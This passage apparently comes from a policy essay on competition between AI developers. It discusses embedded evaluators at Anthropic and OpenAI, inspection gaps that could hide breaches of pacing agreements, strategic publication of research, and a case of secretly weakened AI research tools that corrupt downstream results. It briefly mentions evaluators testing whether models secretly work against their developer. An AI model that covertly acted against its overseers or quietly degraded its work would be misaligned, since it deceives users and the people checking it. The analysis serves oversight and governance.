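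AI developers can't keep their positions in the race entirely secret, because they need to advertise their models to customers and investors. But a saboteur who knows which company has the best public model may not know which has the best unreleased model, or which safety team is holding up a release. Publishing these details would make an attack more useful to the saboteur.

A pacing agreement doesn't require developers to reveal their progress to each other. Suppose two developers agree to stay below a capability level of 100, and one is at 98 while the other is at 70. An inspector can confirm to each that the other is complying, without revealing who leads or by how much. This avoids most of the dangers of disclosure as long as nobody breaks the limit, but each developer has to trust an inspector whose evidence it cannot see.

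### What the embedded evaluators can see

The developers' pledges of September 2026 could provide such inspectors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that each company give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would report incidents, examine how the company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any pacing commitment, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

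Testing only finished models would not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests run shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every model its staff use.

Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Evaluators can see such material and publish their conclusions. OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations, Transluce and Goodfire.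 The table compares the two arrangements for which the most detail is public:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | What Apollo needs to test four agreed claims, for selected models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff approved by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others |
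| Publication | No prior approval | Independent conclusions, but Apollo must prove what staff tell it or get OpenAI to confirm it formally |
| What the company can remove | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable |

Details of METR's access come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Details of Apollo's access come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Both evaluators may tell readers how redactions affected their reports, which lets a rival distinguish a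 clean report from one with important evidence missing.

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations over time.

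For pacing, what inspectors examine matters as much as the access they get. Apollo is investigating whether models secretly work against their developer, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests, while Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. As OpenAI described them, none of these tasks measures how fast the company's capability is growing. METR did measure this at Anthropic, so it can be done.

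The length of a visit also limits what it can reveal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week first assessment. If a company had one six-week inspection a year and broke an agreement the day the inspectors left, the breach could stay hidden for more than ten months. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing fails if rivals take more than three months to notice a breach.

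The evaluators also depend on the companies in other ways. Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it is too small, has close social ties to the industry and can stay only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed such ties and shares a building with some AI company staff. The objection is strongest if Anthropic has something serious to hide, since it could then end the arrangement. But expelling METR would alert rivals and the public, so even an inspector without legal powers makes a secret breach riskier.

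Commercial ties between developers and their evaluators are a clearer problem. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such arrangements.

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators may learn less from staff than their formal access suggests.

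METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle check whether both were keeping to a shared limit. It could also accidentally leak one company's secrets to the other. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols that should reduce this risk, including a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

### Publishing to slow down a rival

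Evaluators reveal a developer's position, and research papers can also reveal the knowledge behind it. *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) explains why a firm that is behind in a race may prefer to publish such knowledge rather than keep it secret. A patent office compares each application with the prior art, meaning what is already publicly known. When the lagging firm publishes partial results, it adds to the prior art, so the leader has to make further progress before its invention is new enough to patent. *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) formalizes this argument in a model in which disclosure prolongs the race.

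For example, suppose a firm needs to be ten steps beyond public knowledge to get a patent. The leader has taken eight steps and the follower four, and each is equally likely to take the next step. The follower has about a 6 per cent chance of winning. If the follower publishes its four steps, which the leader already knows, the patent requires 14 steps in total. The leader then needs six more and the follower ten, and the follower's chance rises to about 15 per cent.

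AI developers rarely compete for a single patent, so publishing doesn't usually extend the race in this way. A follower can still reduce the value of a lead by publishing a method that lets everyone offer what the leader sells. It could also publish a safety test that regulators or large customers then require. If the leader's model failed, the leader would have to do more work before releasing it. This would be a strategic use of safety research, but unlike sabotage, it would make the leader's model safer.

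### Openness about science and openness about safety

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that openness about safety measures and goals is probably beneficial, but that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capability could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrives. The leader might then be unable to use any safety method that caused a delay or made its system perform worse.

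The same conclusion follows from Armstrong and colleagues' formula for two teams, in which the leader's safety is Δ/e and Δ is its lead over the follower. If the leader publishes research that halves Δ, its safety also halves, unless the remaining lead is still large enough for complete safety. Telling the follower only how far behind it is does not change Δ.

There is also an argument for openness about science. If everyone can copy the winner's system, developers gain less by winning, so they have less incentive to cut corners or commit sabotage. This argument is strongest for ordinary commercial prizes and weaker if the first developer to reach superintelligence could prevent others from using what it had published. Bostrom's distinction is also harder to apply when a paper covers both safety and capability.

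### Safety research as a shared good

A published safety method is close to what economists call a public good, since one developer can use it without leaving less for the others. Each company that adopts it lowers the hazard they all share. A developer that fears an accident at a rival therefore has a selfish reason to publish.

The first break-even example for sabotage can be reversed to show when a developer gains from helping its rival. The prize is 100, two developers have equal chances of winning, and each has an accident risk of 0.05. Suppose one publishes a method that lowers its rival's risk to 0.03. The paper also helps the rival develop its model faster, which reduces the publisher's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.49. Publishing lowers the publisher's expected winnings by 0.95 and its expected accident losses by 0.0102 × D, where D is what it would lose in an accident besides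 the prize. It gains from publishing if D is above about 93. If the method doesn't speed up the rival, the publisher gains whenever D is above zero, ignoring the effort of writing the paper.

Developers will still do too little of this research if they consider only their own interests. Suppose a project costs 3 and saves each of five developers 1. Together they save 5, but any one of them would lose 2 by paying for it alone. Governments or a joint fund could pay for such research, and a requirement to publish would spread the benefit to every developer.

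Publication also protects safety research from sabotage. An intruder can delete a company's files, but not the copies of a paper that thousands of people have already downloaded. If the victim can rebuild its safety work from published methods, sabotage causes less delay and adds less danger. If both fall to a tenth in the original sabotage example, the saboteur's largest possible gain falls from 0.95 to 0.095, so even a small risk of punishment would outweigh it. This protection is incomplete because companies keep some test questions secret so that models can't learn the answers in advance, and because a paper can't replace an experienced team.

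### Papers that reveal weaknesses or pass on capability

Safety papers often describe how a developer's own model fails. This helps other researchers look for the same fault, but it also helps critics, competitors' salespeople and anyone who wants to misuse the model. A developer may therefore prefer to publish only flattering results, but this may not work. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that if buyers know a seller has information about its product and could prove it, they will take silence as a bad sign. Customers can draw this conclusion only if they know that the developer ran a particular test, so registering tests before the results are known would make silence more revealing.

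A safety method can also make a model more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly to make systems follow goals that are hard to specify. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied this approach to OpenAI's language models. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The research made models better at doing what users wanted and helped turn chatbots into a commercial product.

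This overlap gives a developer a plausible reason to withhold almost any safety paper. The developer could reduce the problem by publishing a test and its results immediately and delaying only the details that would help a rival build a stronger model.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

The Financial Times article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former research staff told the newspaper about a stricter review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. DeepMind said its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

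If the staff are right about the embargo and its purpose, it is a clear case of strategic delay, because the company held back finished results to protect its position. Six months is also about how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones, so a result might have lost much of its competitive value by the time they could read it. However, the embargo seems to have been aimed mainly at capability research, and the report doesn't establish how many safety papers the embargo delayed.

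One current employee also told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competitors' models. The employee said the company had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT, for fear that publication would look like hostile retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities, and said that it gave other companies a chance to repair flaws before it published them. No public document appears to have confirmed either of the employee's claims.

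Publishing a vulnerability in a rival's system would not be sabotage under the definition used for AI developers, since the paper would leave the rival's work intact and help the rival fix the flaw. Suppressing the paper could harm safety more, because ChatGPT's users would remain exposed. Warning the rival privately before publishing, much as Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged findings in 2025, would avoid most of the hostility without hiding the problem.

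### How much safety work developers publish

Researchers can count safety papers, but not the safety work that companies never publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, about 12 per cent, as work on safety or reliability. Its sample covered five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The study found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that arise once people use them.

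These counts show that developers were publishing a good deal of safety research in the early 2020s, but they don't measure what share of the developers' safety work was published, and they end before the incidents of 2026. A company could publish more papers every year while keeping a growing part of its most important work secret. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their value, since one test that every developer adopts may prevent more harm than dozens of papers that nobody uses.

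Embedded evaluators could count the safety studies a company completed in a year, record how many it published and sort its reasons for withholding the rest. This would show whether commercial secrecy was reducing how much safety research was shared, while revealing little about the company's methods.

### When weakened tools spoil published results

The benefits of publication depend on the results being correct. If a developer secretly weakens the AI tools that researchers use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for about two days, the damage can spread from one project to everyone who reads the resulting paper. Suppose researchers test 100 safety methods that work, and their experiments would normally show that 80 of them do. If hidden limits spoil a quarter of the experiments, the researchers will identify only 60. They may abandon 20 more good methods as a result, and because journals publish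 few failed experiments, others may never learn that those methods deserved another try.

A faulty safety test may be worse, because other developers may copy code that misses dangerous behaviour and conclude that their own models are safe. Repeating the experiment may not reveal the fault, because a second team using the same weakened assistant may get the same faulty code.

The developer that weakened the tool could also be harmed, since its own staff read the same journals. A company trying to slow a rival's capability research might also corrupt the safety research it relies on. The Fable 5 safeguard does not appear to have harmed any published paper.

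Researchers can protect important results by repeating the work with another company's model, or with an open-weight model they run themselves, which no supplier can change without their knowledge. They can also publish their code and name the AI tools they used in writing it, so that if a developer later admits to a hidden limit, other researchers will know which results to check.
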